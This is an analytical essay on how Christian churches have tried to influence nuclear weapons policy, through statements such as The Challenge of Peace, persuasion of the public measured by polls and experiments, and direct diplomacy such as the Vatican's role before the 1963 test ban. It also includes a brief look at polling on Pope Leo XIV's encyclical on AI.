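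In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, Baker (1983) complained that at most 8.5 per cent of the words in the debate had been about theology or Christian ethics. He mainly disagreed with the Bishop of London, Graham Leonard, who had suggested restating just war principles in light of modern weapons. Baker thought that new technology always tempts people to change the rules in this way. If the principle is only that one must be able to stop an aggressor, he argued, it permits any weapon the aggressor has. The just war tradition also requires righteous methods, and nuclear weapons cause lasting environmental damage and genetic harm to the unborn.

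The Synod later became more critical. In 2007 it voted by 165 to 149 for an amendment suggesting that renewing Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear system, was contrary to the spirit of international law and the ethics behind it. In 2018 it voted by 260 to 26 to urge the government to respond positively to the new UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Christian Today's *Why the CofE's General Synod made the right call on nuclear arms*.

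Canadian Anglicans had clearly condemned nuclear weapons much earlier. Spencer (1983), in *Anglicans adopt N-war resolution*, reported that their synod declared developing, producing or using them contrary to the will of God. Canada had no nuclear weapons of its own, which probably made the decision easier.

### How the American bishops wrote *The Challenge of Peace*

In 1980 the American Catholic bishops decided to re-examine war and peace, and they spent more than two years doing so. A committee under Joseph Bernardin, the Archbishop of Chicago, circulated successive drafts so that critics could respond before the final vote. It heard from serving and former officials, military experts and protesters against American nuclear strategy. In January 1983 it met European bishops and Vatican officials in Rome.

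Reagan's officials tried to change the text and partly succeeded. According to Christianity Today's report of the vote, they persuaded the bishops to acknowledge the administration's interest in arms control and to record its opposition to targeting civilians. The text thus included both the official position on targeting and the bishops' doubts about it.

The committee had earlier called on the superpowers to "halt" nuclear weapons development, but in the third draft, released in April, it changed the verb to "curb". The bishops seemed to have given in to the White House. At their meeting in Chicago they restored "halt", and on 3 May 1983 they adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9.

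The word mattered because of the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Reagan opposed it. The bishops' wording was almost identical, and most readers probably noticed, though the bishops said in a footnote that they had chosen their own language to avoid being identified with a specific political initiative.

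In January, Pope John Paul II also recommended that the committee distinguish official Church teaching from practical applications of it, and note that the Soviet Union did not accept the Church's moral authority. Near the beginning of the final letter, the bishops explain that its statements do not all have the same authority. The ban on killing civilians binds every Catholic, whereas the bishops' call for NATO to renounce first use was a judgement about particular circumstances, which Catholics had to consider seriously but could reject.

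The bishops gave deterrence what they called "strictly conditioned" acceptance and set three criteria for it:

- Its only purpose may be to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which rules out plans to fight and win a long nuclear war.
- A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack, but may not seek superiority.
- Each new weapon or change of strategy must make disarmament more likely.

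These criteria were much more specific than John Paul II's sentence. The bishops used them to oppose weapons that were both vulnerable to attack and able to destroy the other side's missiles quickly, because such weapons tempt each government to fire first. In a footnote, they said several experts would put two American missiles of the time, the MX and Pershing II, in that category.

The letter satisfied neither wing of the Church. The bishops acknowledged that many Catholics, including some bishops, wanted them to reject deterrence and feared that others would use even conditional acceptance to justify an arms build-up. Bullert reports the opposite complaint, that some dioceses taught the letter as a case for outright pacifism. He also reports that French bishops thought a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would weaken NATO.

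Despite these disputes, the American bishops and the English Synod had reached similar positions. Both opposed first use but tolerated deterrence for the time being. Holtam (1988) compared Catholic, Anglican, Lutheran and Quaker statements in *The churches and the bomb* and found that practical agreement in the 1980s had partly hidden the theological differences.

### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

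In 1986 the United Methodist bishops in the United States broke with this consensus. In their pastoral letter *In Defense of Creation*, they rejected any use of nuclear weapons and said that deterrence should no longer have the churches' blessing, even as a temporary measure. The Catholic bishops reviewed their position two years later and kept it. Pax Christi, a Catholic peace group whose members included more than sixty American bishops, criticised them for not condemning deterrence outright.

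Ten years later Pax Christi's bishops decided that the condition was not being met. The Cold War was over, but the nuclear powers still planned to keep their weapons. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, quotes their 1998 statement that the moral legitimacy they had once reluctantly granted to nuclear weapons "is now lacking". The institute attributes the statement to the American bishops as a whole, but it came only from those in Pax Christi. The Holy See's representative at the United Nations had already said that nuclear weapons could not be justified and deserved condemnation.

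The Vatican had also come to doubt that deterrence kept the peace, which had been the best argument for tolerating nuclear weapons. A study document it released in 2014 argued that deterrence had made the world less secure, because in a world of many powers it gave other countries a reason to build their own bombs. The Vatican had changed its reading of the facts since 1982 while keeping the same principles about killing civilians.

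Pope Francis completed the change in November 2017, when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them, 35 years after John Paul II accepted deterrence "in current conditions." In Japan in 2019, Francis called both use and possession immoral (Ploughshares' *Under Pope Leo XIV, What's Next for the Catholic Church's Nuclear Weapons* quotes the speech).

Leo XIV maintained this position in *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Leo rejected the "widespread yet erroneous belief" that security depends on nuclear deterrence. Read alone, those words mean only that deterrence is unnecessary for security, which is a weaker claim than Francis's that possessing nuclear weapons is immoral. But Love, a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, sees no difference between the two popes and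 says that Leo invokes Francis's teaching on possession.

Love also argues that the American bishops' 1983 letter is outdated, partly because of its lower rank. That is fair, but the bishops had taken their conditional acceptance of deterrence from a pope, so papal teaching has also changed since then.

### Religious support for nuclear weapons

Some Christians have defended nuclear weapons without much reluctance. In 1950, fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire's International Council of Churches declared that using the bomb, if necessary, to defend human freedom would not violate any moral principle. Edmund Walsh, a Jesuit at Georgetown University, thought that Truman could justly strike first if he had sound reason to believe an enemy was ready to attack. He told Time that neither theology nor morals required a nation to commit suicide by waiting for the first blow. Walsh took seriously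 a government's duty to protect its people, but his argument assumed that the government would read the warning signs correctly.

Other conservatives thought churches should leave the subject alone. *Christ and Atom Bomb* (1957), from the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, criticised World Council leaders for asking governments to suspend nuclear tests. It argued that the early Church had preached Christ and cared for the sick, and had not promoted "survival programs for unregenerate men". On this view, a church that campaigns on weapons neglects preaching Christ, which only the church can do.

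By the 1980s many American evangelicals were willing to campaign, but against the nuclear freeze. On 8 March 1983, two months before the Catholic vote, Reagan asked the National Association of Evangelicals to oppose the freeze, in the same speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Jerry Falwell, the Baptist preacher who led the Moral Majority, also campaigned against it. These evangelicals believed that God gives governments the duty to defend their people, and that an atheist state which persecuted Christians could not be trusted with an arms agreement. But Billy Graham, the most famous evangelist of the period, had called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons.

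The Russian Orthodox Church has formed a much closer bond with its country's nuclear forces. Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli political scientist, describes it in *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019). In the 1990s, when the Russian state could barely pay its weapons scientists, clergy spoke up for them. Priests have since ministered to missile and submarine crews and blessed their weapons, and branches of the nuclear forces have adopted patron saints. The closed town of Sarov, where scientists designed the first Soviet bomb, was once home to Saint Seraphim, one of the most revered Russian saints.

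Priests who blessed missiles that the state already had are unlikely to have changed nuclear policy. The clergy's support for the scientists in the 1990s is better evidence of influence, because the government's commitment to the scientists was then in doubt. But the generals had their own strong reasons to keep the weapons, and Russia would probably have kept them without the Church.

### What each position gained and lost

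Churches that accepted deterrence on conditions kept their access to ministers, who gained access to the churches in turn. When Goodall briefed about thirty Catholic bishops in January 1983, Cardinal Basil Hume, the Archbishop of Westminster, let him stay for their closing discussion. In a letter to a Foreign Office colleague, Goodall reported which bishops opposed the bomb outright, which were wavering and which arguments to use on them. He wanted to keep the bishops from "giving collective support to the Peace Movement". Hume told him how gratified the bishops were by the Foreign Secretary's attention, and stressed that they had not wanted to lay down the law.

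This account comes from one official, who had an interest in reporting success. But he gave it in a private letter, and it shows how a government can use a friendly meeting to influence a church. The bishops left without a common position, and Hume doubted they could reach one.

The American bishops also had access to officials, and they used it to get written statements on targeting, which anyone could then compare with the war plans. They got these statements partly because they had published a detailed position that the White House wanted to change.

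Being specific also had drawbacks. The bishops said they were teachers, not technicians, so they depended on experts, and critics could attack their choice of experts. When they judged Reagan's proposed missile defences in 1988, the general in charge of the programme complained that they had not asked his office for technical information. Bernardin replied that administration officials had briefed the committee for "most of one day". A specific recommendation can also look wrong later. In 1988 the archbishop for the American armed forces, Joseph Ryan, argued that if governments had taken the bishops' advice on a freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union would never have signed their 1987 treaty eliminating a class of missiles.

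Outright support for nuclear deterrence brought evangelicals a president's attention and gave Russian clergy a place inside the armed forces. That support also made it harder for either group to object later to a particular weapon or plan.

Condemnation is the easiest position to understand, and because it sets no conditions, a government cannot claim to have met them. But condemnation can also lead a government to stop listening, as Baker's working party found when the minister dismissed its main recommendations within weeks. The Holy See risks less than a national church because it does not depend on any one government for a hearing. It kept its place at the United Nations after condemning the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017, having just helped to negotiate the treaty banning them there.

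## Persuading believers and the public: evidence from polls and experiments

A church that has settled on a position can try to persuade its members, hoping that a government that ignores bishops will listen to voters. The American Catholic bishops wanted *The Challenge of Peace* to turn the public against the arms race. Pope Leo's call for informed users and for a politics able to slow AI down also depends partly on ordinary people agreeing with him.

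Researchers can study persuasion more directly than most other kinds of religious influence. They can ask the same question before and after a church speaks, or tell only half of a sample what the pope thinks.

### A sharp shift among Catholics in 1984

The fullest study of the bishops' letter is *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist Kenneth Wald. Wald relied mainly on the General Social Survey, a survey of a new national sample of Americans in most years. One of its regular questions was whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense".

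Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, reported in a 1985 newspaper article that Catholic opposition to weapons spending had risen by 20 points after the bishops adopted their letter in May 1983. Wald confirmed that Catholics had reacted sharply against military spending, but he found that the reaction did not last.

Two details suggest that the bishops contributed to the shift in Catholic opinion. First, the Catholics who responded most were those with the strongest ties to their church, even though devout Catholics had tended to be more nationalistic than others in earlier decades. Catholics had also made up only one per cent of American conscientious objectors in the two world wars, though theirs was the largest denomination. Second, Catholic opinion on other kinds of public spending stayed much the same, so Catholics had not simply become more liberal about everything.

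The 20-point figure is still less reliable than it looks. The question was about military spending as a whole, while the bishops had written mainly about nuclear weapons. The survey's organisers also experimented with the wording in 1984. About a third of the sample heard the old question, and the rest were split about evenly between questions about "national defense" and "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only answers to the old question. Since about a quarter of Americans were Catholic, his 1984 figure came from a small group, which makes it more prone to random error.

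Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only with the old wording, which mentioned armaments. They concluded that the two groups held much the same views on defence spending. Wald replied that the old question was better because it was more precise. He has a point, since the bishops had criticised armaments and had never opposed national defence. But if Catholics differed from Protestants only when asked about armaments, the bishops had probably not changed their members' views deeply.

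### Why the comparison with Protestants matters

Even a reliable 20-point rise among Catholics would not show that the bishops caused it. Reagan had been raising the defence budget since 1981, and Americans of every religion may have come to think it was large enough. To separate the letter's effect from a general change in opinion, researchers need to compare Catholics with a group that went through the same events but had no particular reason to listen to Catholic bishops, and Protestants are the obvious choice.

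The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the change among Catholics, by subtracting the share who opposed military spending before the letter from the share who opposed it afterwards.
2. Find the change among Protestants over the same period.
3. Subtract the Protestant change from the Catholic change.

Suppose Catholic opposition had risen by 20 points and Protestant opposition by 15. The letter could then account for about 5 points of the Catholic increase, and the other 15 would have happened anyway. If Protestant opposition had not changed, the letter could account for all 20.

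The same sum can be written another way:

(Catholics after − Catholics before) − (Protestants after − Protestants before)
= (Catholics after − Protestants after) − (Catholics before − Protestants before)

The second line is useful because it needs only the gap between Catholics and Protestants at each date. Gallup periodically asked its own question about defence spending. In 1985, two years after the bishops voted, Catholics were 5 points more likely than Protestants to say that the United States spent too much. According to Wald, the gap had been about the same size before the letter, so the letter had no visible effect on how Catholics differed from Protestants.

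The letter may still have had an effect. Catholic opinion could have jumped in 1984 and fallen back by 1985, as Wald's reading of the General Social Survey would suggest. The comparison also assumes that Catholic and Protestant opinion would have changed by the same amount without the letter. If the publicity made some Protestants more critical of the arms race too, subtracting their change would hide part of the letter's effect.

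### How few Catholics heard of the letter

The bishops put much more effort into writing the letter than into getting it to their members. By 1987 fewer than a third of Catholics reported any familiarity with it. Wald was not surprised, since most Americans pay little attention to public affairs. He cited a finding that six times as many Americans could name the judge on the television programme *The People's Court* as could name the chief justice of the Supreme Court.

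The clergy did little to help. In the diocese of Richmond, only 10 per cent of parishioners learned of the letter from the pulpit. One official said that the bishops' conference had acted as a clearing house for information and had given parishes no programme or guidelines for discussing the text. The same official said that nobody had surveyed the letter's effect three years after its publication.

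In a 1989 survey, only 28 per cent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, the lowest figure for any of six political issues. The figure was almost the same for Protestants, whose churches had published nothing as prominent as the bishops' letter. More than 70 per cent of Catholics had received guidance from their clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. So parish priests could reach most of their congregations on political questions, but most did not try to do so on nuclear weapons.

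Monmouth University Polling Institute's *U.S. Catholics Look Forward to Pope's Visit* (2015) describes a telephone poll of 1,009 adults that began on 31 August 2015, less than three months after Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment. Half of the Catholics polled were unsure whether they agreed with him about climate change. On nuclear weapons, 60 per cent had not heard enough about his views to say whether they agreed, although 61 per cent thought he should speak out on the subject.

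Low awareness of a letter may understate its influence. Wald acknowledged that by 1987 many Catholics might have absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing their source, but the steady gap between Catholics and Protestants gives this possibility little support.

### Whether the bishops led or followed

Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a book about the letter, viewed the bishops' achievement more favourably. In *Bombs away* (1988), a U.S. Catholic article about readers' opinions on nuclear weapons, he called the low awareness figure misleading on its own. He preferred a University of Notre Dame survey from 1983, when publicity for the letter was at its peak, which found that 92 per cent of Catholics supported a nuclear freeze by both superpowers. Catholic support had ranged from 70 to 84 per cent in Gallup's polls between 1982 and 1984, and Castelli credited the bishops with the difference.

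However, the Notre Dame project studied parish life, so its respondents were probably more active in the Church than Gallup's. Active Catholics may have supported the freeze more strongly because they had heard the bishops, or they may have done so before hearing them. The difference between 84 and 92 per cent is also smaller than the swing within Gallup's own results.

Gallup's figures better fit the opposite reading, that the bishops adopted a view most of their members already held. At least 70 per cent of Catholics supported a freeze in 1982, before the bishops voted. Castelli himself said that bishops "very often take positions that agree with the majority of American Catholics". The magazine concluded that Catholics widely accepted the letter because it expressed what they had long thought.

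Both accounts could be partly true. The bishops may have strengthened the views of members who already agreed with them, or given those members a reason to raise the subject with a congressman. But persuading people who disagree is much harder, and the freeze was a poor test of whether the bishops could do it.

### Francis and climate change

Climate change was a better test because American conservatives were much less concerned about it than liberals were. Campaigners hoped that *Laudato Si'* would win over conservative Catholics in particular.

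The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,381 American adults before the encyclical came out in June 2015 and 602 of them again afterwards. This let the researchers see how individuals changed, which the General Social Survey's fresh samples did not allow. In *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, the center reports that hearing of the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it hurt the poor most.

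The researchers did find an indirect effect. People who knew of the encyclical tended to find Francis more credible on climate change, and people who found him credible were more likely to accept his message. But the gain in credibility came mainly from liberals. Asheley Landrum, who led the study, said "the Pope excited his base". Non-Catholics who had heard of the encyclical gave Francis more credit on the harm to the poor than those who had not, but among Catholics, having heard of it made no difference.

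Li and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, used national surveys with extra samples of Catholics. They found that views were more polarised among people who had heard of the encyclical than among those who had not. Liberals who had heard of it were more worried about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose pope and political allies disagreed, gave Francis less credibility on the subject.

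Comparing people who have and have not heard of the encyclical cannot show whether it drove Americans apart, because people were not randomly assigned to hear of it. Those who follow the news closely are more likely to have heard of an encyclical, and they also tend to have stronger political opinions, so they might have been just as polarised if Francis had written nothing.

### Adding the pope's name to a proposal

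Experiments solve this problem by randomly assigning who receives the message. In late 2015, the political scientist David Buckley tested a message from Pope Francis on a national sample of American Catholic voters and compared it with a similar message from unnamed environmental leaders. Ladini and Faggiana review his results, along with other experiments, in *Pope Francis as an influential leader* (2024). Overall, Francis's message had no significant effect on what people thought caused climate change or on whether they wanted the government to act, but it made them more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. Among people who already supported Francis, it had a substantial effect on all three opinions.

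Ladini and Faggiana then ran their own experiment in Italy. At Easter 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Francis had proposed a universal basic wage for workers without secure jobs. Between 17 April and 15 May, the researchers asked 4,601 Italians about a basic income for every worker, including temporary and self-employed ones. They randomly assigned each respondent a question that began with either "Some people proposed" or "Pope Francis proposed" and was otherwise identical.

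Pope Francis's name raised the share who were totally in favour from 20.9 to 26.0 per cent. The share in favour to any degree rose much less, from 68.2 to 70.1 per cent, so the name seems mostly to have turned mild supporters into firm ones. On a scale from 1 (totally against) to 4 (totally in favour), average support rose by 0.09.

That small average effect combined opposite reactions, depending on how much respondents trusted Francis, which they rated from 0 to 10. His name raised support by an estimated 0.21 points on the four-point scale among those with complete trust in him and lowered it by 0.17 among those with none. The estimated effect was zero at a trust score of about 4.5. The Italian average was 6.6, so his name raised support overall. In a country that trusted him less, the same endorsement could have reduced support.

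The effect also varied with political views, from largest on the far left to close to zero on the far right. Being a practising Catholic made little difference once the researchers controlled for age, education and similar factors. This is surprising if papal influence is a matter of believers obeying their leader, and it differs from what Wald found about Catholics in 1984. In another Italian experiment that Ladini and Faggiana review, a message from Francis made highly religious people less willing to support a tax on meat.

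The effect measured in Italy may be too small or too large. Newspapers had covered Francis's letter only days earlier, so some respondents who read "Some people proposed" probably knew that he was one of them, which would make the measured effect too small. But Italy is a favourable place for such a test, since about 72 per cent of Italians called themselves Catholic in 2019 and 91 per cent viewed Francis favourably in a 2014 poll. The respondents had also volunteered for an online panel. The researchers recorded their answers immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

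Wald reported two studies from the 1980s in which people accepted the letter's message just as readily whether or not they knew it came from the bishops. Francis was better known and more divisive than any American bishop, which may be why his name could push people in both directions.

### Leo XIV and AI

Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, and two large American polls were under way within a week. Neither is good evidence of what the encyclical did, though some Catholic and local newspapers presented poll results as support for it.

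Pollsters have mostly asked whether people like Leo. In June 2025, soon after his election, AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) found that 44 per cent of the public viewed him favourably. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked about him twice, and Smith's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) analyses the answers of the 1,848 Catholics in its latest sample. YouGov (2026) asked about him in April and again just after the encyclical appeared.

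| Date of poll | Pollster | All adults: favourable / unfavourable | Catholics: favourable / unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AP-NORC | 44% / 10% | 65% / few |
| July–August 2025 | Pew | 62% / 8% | 84% / 4% |
| 17–20 April 2026 | YouGov | 55% / 24% | – |
| 26 May–1 June 2026 | Pew | 61% / 18% | 78% / 12% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | 55% / 23% | – |

The first two rows show why different pollsters' figures cannot be compared. Catholic support appears to jump by 19 points in a few weeks. Some of that may be real, but AP-NORC's respondents could say that they did not know enough about Leo, and 46 per cent of the public said this. Pew's respondents who had no opinion could only say that they had never heard of him or leave the question blank. Many people who knew little about him probably gave Pew a favourable answer out of general goodwill. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 7 per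 cent of Catholics said they knew a lot about Leo, and a quarter knew nothing, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Pew finds US Catholics ‘like what they’ve seen so far’*.

Pew found Leo somewhat less popular among Catholics than in its earlier poll. Nearly all of the new hostility came from Catholics who were Republicans or leaned Republican, among whom his unfavourable rating rose from 6 to 22 per cent. Among Democrats it rose only from 2 to 5. The encyclical is an unlikely cause, because Pew began interviewing the day after Leo published it. In April he had spoken out against the war in Iran, and President Trump had called him weak on crime and terrible on foreign policy. YouGov's two polls help separate the effects of these events, since its April poll came after the quarrel and before the encyclical. Leo's ratings hardly changed between the two polls.

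These ratings measure Leo's popularity, which might at most help him persuade people about AI. At the end of May, YouGov polled people on five statements about AI itself, two of them adapted from Leo's words. It found that 83 per cent agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain and does not know from within what love or friendship mean, and 61 per cent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they do not abandon their capacity for relationship and love.

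In a Catholic news report, *Poll*, Scanlon (2026) treated this as public support for the pope, writing that 61 per cent of Americans "agreed with Pope Leo". She also gave his net favourability as plus 37 points, but YouGov's published results put it at plus 32. Her more serious mistake was to describe respondents as agreeing with Leo, because YouGov had left his name off the statements and most respondents had no way of knowing that a pope was behind them. Neither statement proposes a law, so a person could agree with both and still oppose every demand in the encyclical.

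People who disliked Leo agreed with his statements about as often as those who liked him. YouGov took this as a sign that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That may be true only when his name isn't attached to them. In April, his net favourability was minus 13 points among Republicans and plus 76 among Democrats. If Americans react as the Italians did, putting his name on a proposal to regulate AI could increase support among Democrats but reduce it among Republicans. This would put at risk a level of bipartisan agreement that is unusual in American politics, since 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans already think AI is advancing too quickly.

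Like the American bishops on the freeze, Leo took a position that much of the public already held. On a similar question in YouGov's poll of 9–11 May, 71 per cent of all adults said AI was moving too fast, compared with 65 per cent after the encyclical. The wording differed, so the fall may mean nothing, but there was no surge towards the pope's position. In a poll that Elon University released the previous September, more than half of 1,005 adults expected AI to do more harm than good to human capacities such as empathy and deep thought. Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026) reported this and rightly described a match, which is all these figures show.

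Evidence on how religious groups differ over AI is much thinner. ACS Technologies, which sells management software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026 and reported in *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) that many Catholics already shared Leo's conviction that AI should serve humanity and not replace it. Its main finding was that Catholics accept AI as a tool for ministry. The company has an interest in that result, which doesn't show whether Catholics want governments to regulate frontier AI.

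YouGov did not ask whether its respondents had heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, so its poll cannot even support the kind of comparison that researchers made after *Laudato Si'*. A new poll cannot measure what people thought before 25 May, although panels such as Pew's, which return to the same people, may hold earlier answers about AI. A pollster could still run a cheap experiment by describing one of Leo's specific demands, such as independent oversight of AI companies, to a sample and naming him as its source to only half of them. YouGov has already polled two of his vaguer statements without his name, so adding a version with his name would begin to show whether he persuades anyone.

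## Pressing nuclear governments: the test ban, the freeze and the Dutch missile decision

Churches can approach a government directly, without first winning over the public. In December 1962 the Vatican sent an American magazine editor to Moscow to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to free an imprisoned archbishop. Khrushchev used the meeting to say that he wanted a treaty against nuclear tests. Twenty years later, American and Dutch churches worked mainly by joining or leading mass movements. In all three cases governments moved some way towards what the churches wanted, but they also had other reasons to do so.

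### The Vatican's messenger and the test ban treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allows them underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August 1963.

The National Security Archive's *Current "Mini-Nukes" Debate Echoes Test Ban Failure 40 Years Ago* (2003) traces the movement for a test ban to worldwide fear in the late 1950s that radioactive fallout was harming public health. In 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which called on all countries to stop testing immediately. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protests at home and abroad led President Eisenhower's administration to make a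 testing halt its top priority for arms talks, although Eisenhower had preferred other ideas. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in October 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the other two soon followed.

The test ban talks were stuck on how to detect cheating. According to ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official American history, the United States wanted to inspect a few suspicious sites each year because it thought instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union said inspections were unnecessary and suspected they would be used for spying.

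In *The improbable triumvirate*, Cousins (1971) recalls attending a conference of American and Soviet citizens in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Felix Morlion, a priest who ran a university in Rome, arrived and telephoned the Vatican. Pope John XXIII offered to propose that the Soviet Union stop its military shipments to Cuba and the United States lift its blockade. Moscow accepted, but President Kennedy replied that the real issue was the missiles already on the island. John left the proposal out of his appeal, which asked leaders in general terms to avoid a catastrophe.

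Morlion then arranged for Cousins to visit Khrushchev on the Vatican's behalf. In Rome, Cardinal Augustin Bea asked Cousins to seek better conditions for believers of all religions and the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviet government had imprisoned eighteen years earlier. Kennedy gave Cousins the message that he wanted friendly relations with the Soviet Union and that a test ban was one step the two countries could take immediately.

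The requests that Cousins records from his meetings in Rome before the trip do not include a test ban. According to the second part of his memoir, later reprinted in the Ukrainian magazine Patriyarkhat, he had talked with Khrushchev for nearly three hours and stood up to leave when Khrushchev told him to sit down and asked after Kennedy. Khrushchev then said they should agree on a treaty against testing right away.

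Khrushchev was much less willing to free Slipyj. He said it would make relations with the Vatican worse, because newspapers would print headlines about Communist torture. But two days after Cousins got back to New York, the Soviet ambassador told him that Khrushchev had ordered the archbishop's release. This is the Vatican's clearest success in the episode, because it had asked for one specific thing and Khrushchev granted it within weeks, at some risk of embarrassment.

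The test ban took longer. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, gives the sequence:

- December 1962: five days after the meeting, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban.
- Early 1963: the talks stalled. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, thinking that this would satisfy Kennedy, who then asked for more.
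- April 1963: Cousins returned to Moscow at Kennedy's request. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was Kennedy's.
- 10 June 1963: Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that called for a fresh start with the Soviet Union. Cousins had proposed the speech and written a draft.
- 25 July 1963: negotiators in Moscow agreed the treaty.

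Khrushchev told an American diplomat that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to an editorial note in the State Department's published records.

### Who deserves credit for the treaty

The record is unusually good for private diplomacy. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* reproduces a note in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that the Vatican had invited Cousins to go to Moscow. But Rusk was recording what Cousins had told him, and most other details come from Cousins's memoir. Pietrobon (2016), a historian who also used secret White House recordings, concludes that Cousins played a small part in the larger effort but stepped in at a pivotal moment.

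Cousins deserves most of that credit. The Vatican gave him the reason for his first visit and probably some goodwill, since Khrushchev admired Pope John's conduct during the Cuban missile crisis. But by April Cousins was carrying a message from Kennedy, who could also have written to Khrushchev or sent a diplomat.

Khrushchev had strong reasons of his own to want an agreement. According to Rusk's note, a Soviet official, Zhukov, warned that after Cuba "the Chairman has to have some results for his policy" of seeking agreements with the West, or Soviet policy would have to change. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials thought a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. These motives, along with the public's fear of fallout, could explain a treaty even if John had never sent anyone to Moscow.

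The treaty's terms also suggest that the governments sidestepped their dispute over inspections. Cousins had helped to calm it, but the negotiators never agreed on how many inspections there should be. Instead, they left underground tests, the reason for inspections, out of the ban.

John's encyclical *Pacem in Terris* is an even less likely cause. He issued it on 11 April 1963, four months after Khrushchev's letter and two months before Kennedy's speech, so it could have influenced the speech. But it called for a ban on nuclear weapons, and the treaty removed none. Wittner's account of how Cousins and Kennedy's speechwriter prepared the speech does not mention the encyclical. Cousins, who had good reason to praise John, describes the encyclical and the speech as parts of the same hopeful moment but does not claim that one led to the other.

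The churches could also have helped when the treaty went to the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. Approval required two-thirds of those voting, or 66, so church lobbying decided the outcome only if it kept at least fifteen senators from voting no. Wittner credits the administration's lobbying, a citizens' committee that Cousins directed and strong public feeling, and names no church. Not all Christian commentary favoured the treaty. Christianity Today's *Test Ban* carried a retired admiral's prediction that within eighteen months the United States would be unable to deter a Soviet surprise attack.

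The governments reached the fourth level of change by giving up atmospheric tests, but the sacrifice was modest. Underground tests became routine and the arms race continued, as the National Security Archive points out. The Vatican's own contribution was smaller. It helped two governments resume talks that both wanted, which counts as some influence on the agenda.

### The freeze movement and Reagan

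Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. According to Knopf, his administration meant to delay new arms talks until it had completed a huge programme of new nuclear weapons. The freeze movement wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building them. Randall Forsberg, a researcher who ran an institute on disarmament, did much to inspire the movement. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that it won the support of mainstream religious organisations, along with professional bodies, trade unions and nearly all peace groups.

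Reagan's officials took the freeze movement seriously. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history by Maar, describes a White House group on nuclear issues that organised publicity against the freeze, especially in states that were about to vote on it. In November 1982 Reagan accused "Soviet agents" of starting the movement. The following March he asked the National Association of Evangelicals to oppose it.

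The Reagan administration gave the Catholic bishops private attention. On 29 July 1982, staff of the National Security Council, who advised the president on defence and foreign policy, drafted a five-page letter about the bishops' pastoral letter, which was then at an early stage. William Clark, the national security adviser, was to send it to Clare Boothe Luce, a former ambassador and board member of a Catholic peace centre, who had asked for comments. The draft is in a Reagan Library folder titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, which places the bishops alongside Soviet covert propaganda.

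The staff complained that the bishops had left out Reagan's arms control proposals. They hoped the bishops would study the proposals and strongly support them, which would be "enormously helpful" in showing the world that America was serious. Officials wanted the bishops' approval badly enough to work for it, which is good evidence of the bishops' moral authority. But the letter is not evidence that the bishops changed American policy, because it defends every part of existing policy that it discusses, including the threat to use nuclear weapons first.

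Clark's January 1983 assurance to the bishops about Soviet civilians was less of a concession than it appeared, because it used almost the same words as his staff's draft from six months earlier. The bishops had obtained a public explanation of a policy that officials already claimed to follow.

### Whether the churches brought Reagan to the table

In early 1981, West European leaders pressed Reagan to resume talks on medium-range missiles in Europe, and his officials were sharply divided over whether to agree. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, sees in this dispute the first signs that public protest was having an effect. By July 1982, as Clark's staff told Luce, the United States was proposing to eliminate all American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles and to cut the warheads on long-range ballistic missiles by a third.

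The bishops adopted their pastoral letter in May 1983, so the letter cannot have caused either proposal. Its second draft came out in November 1982, days before nine states voted on the freeze. Eight of the nine voted in favour, and Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* described those states as following the bishops' advice. But most Catholics, and most Americans, already supported a freeze, and few voters could have read the long draft in time.

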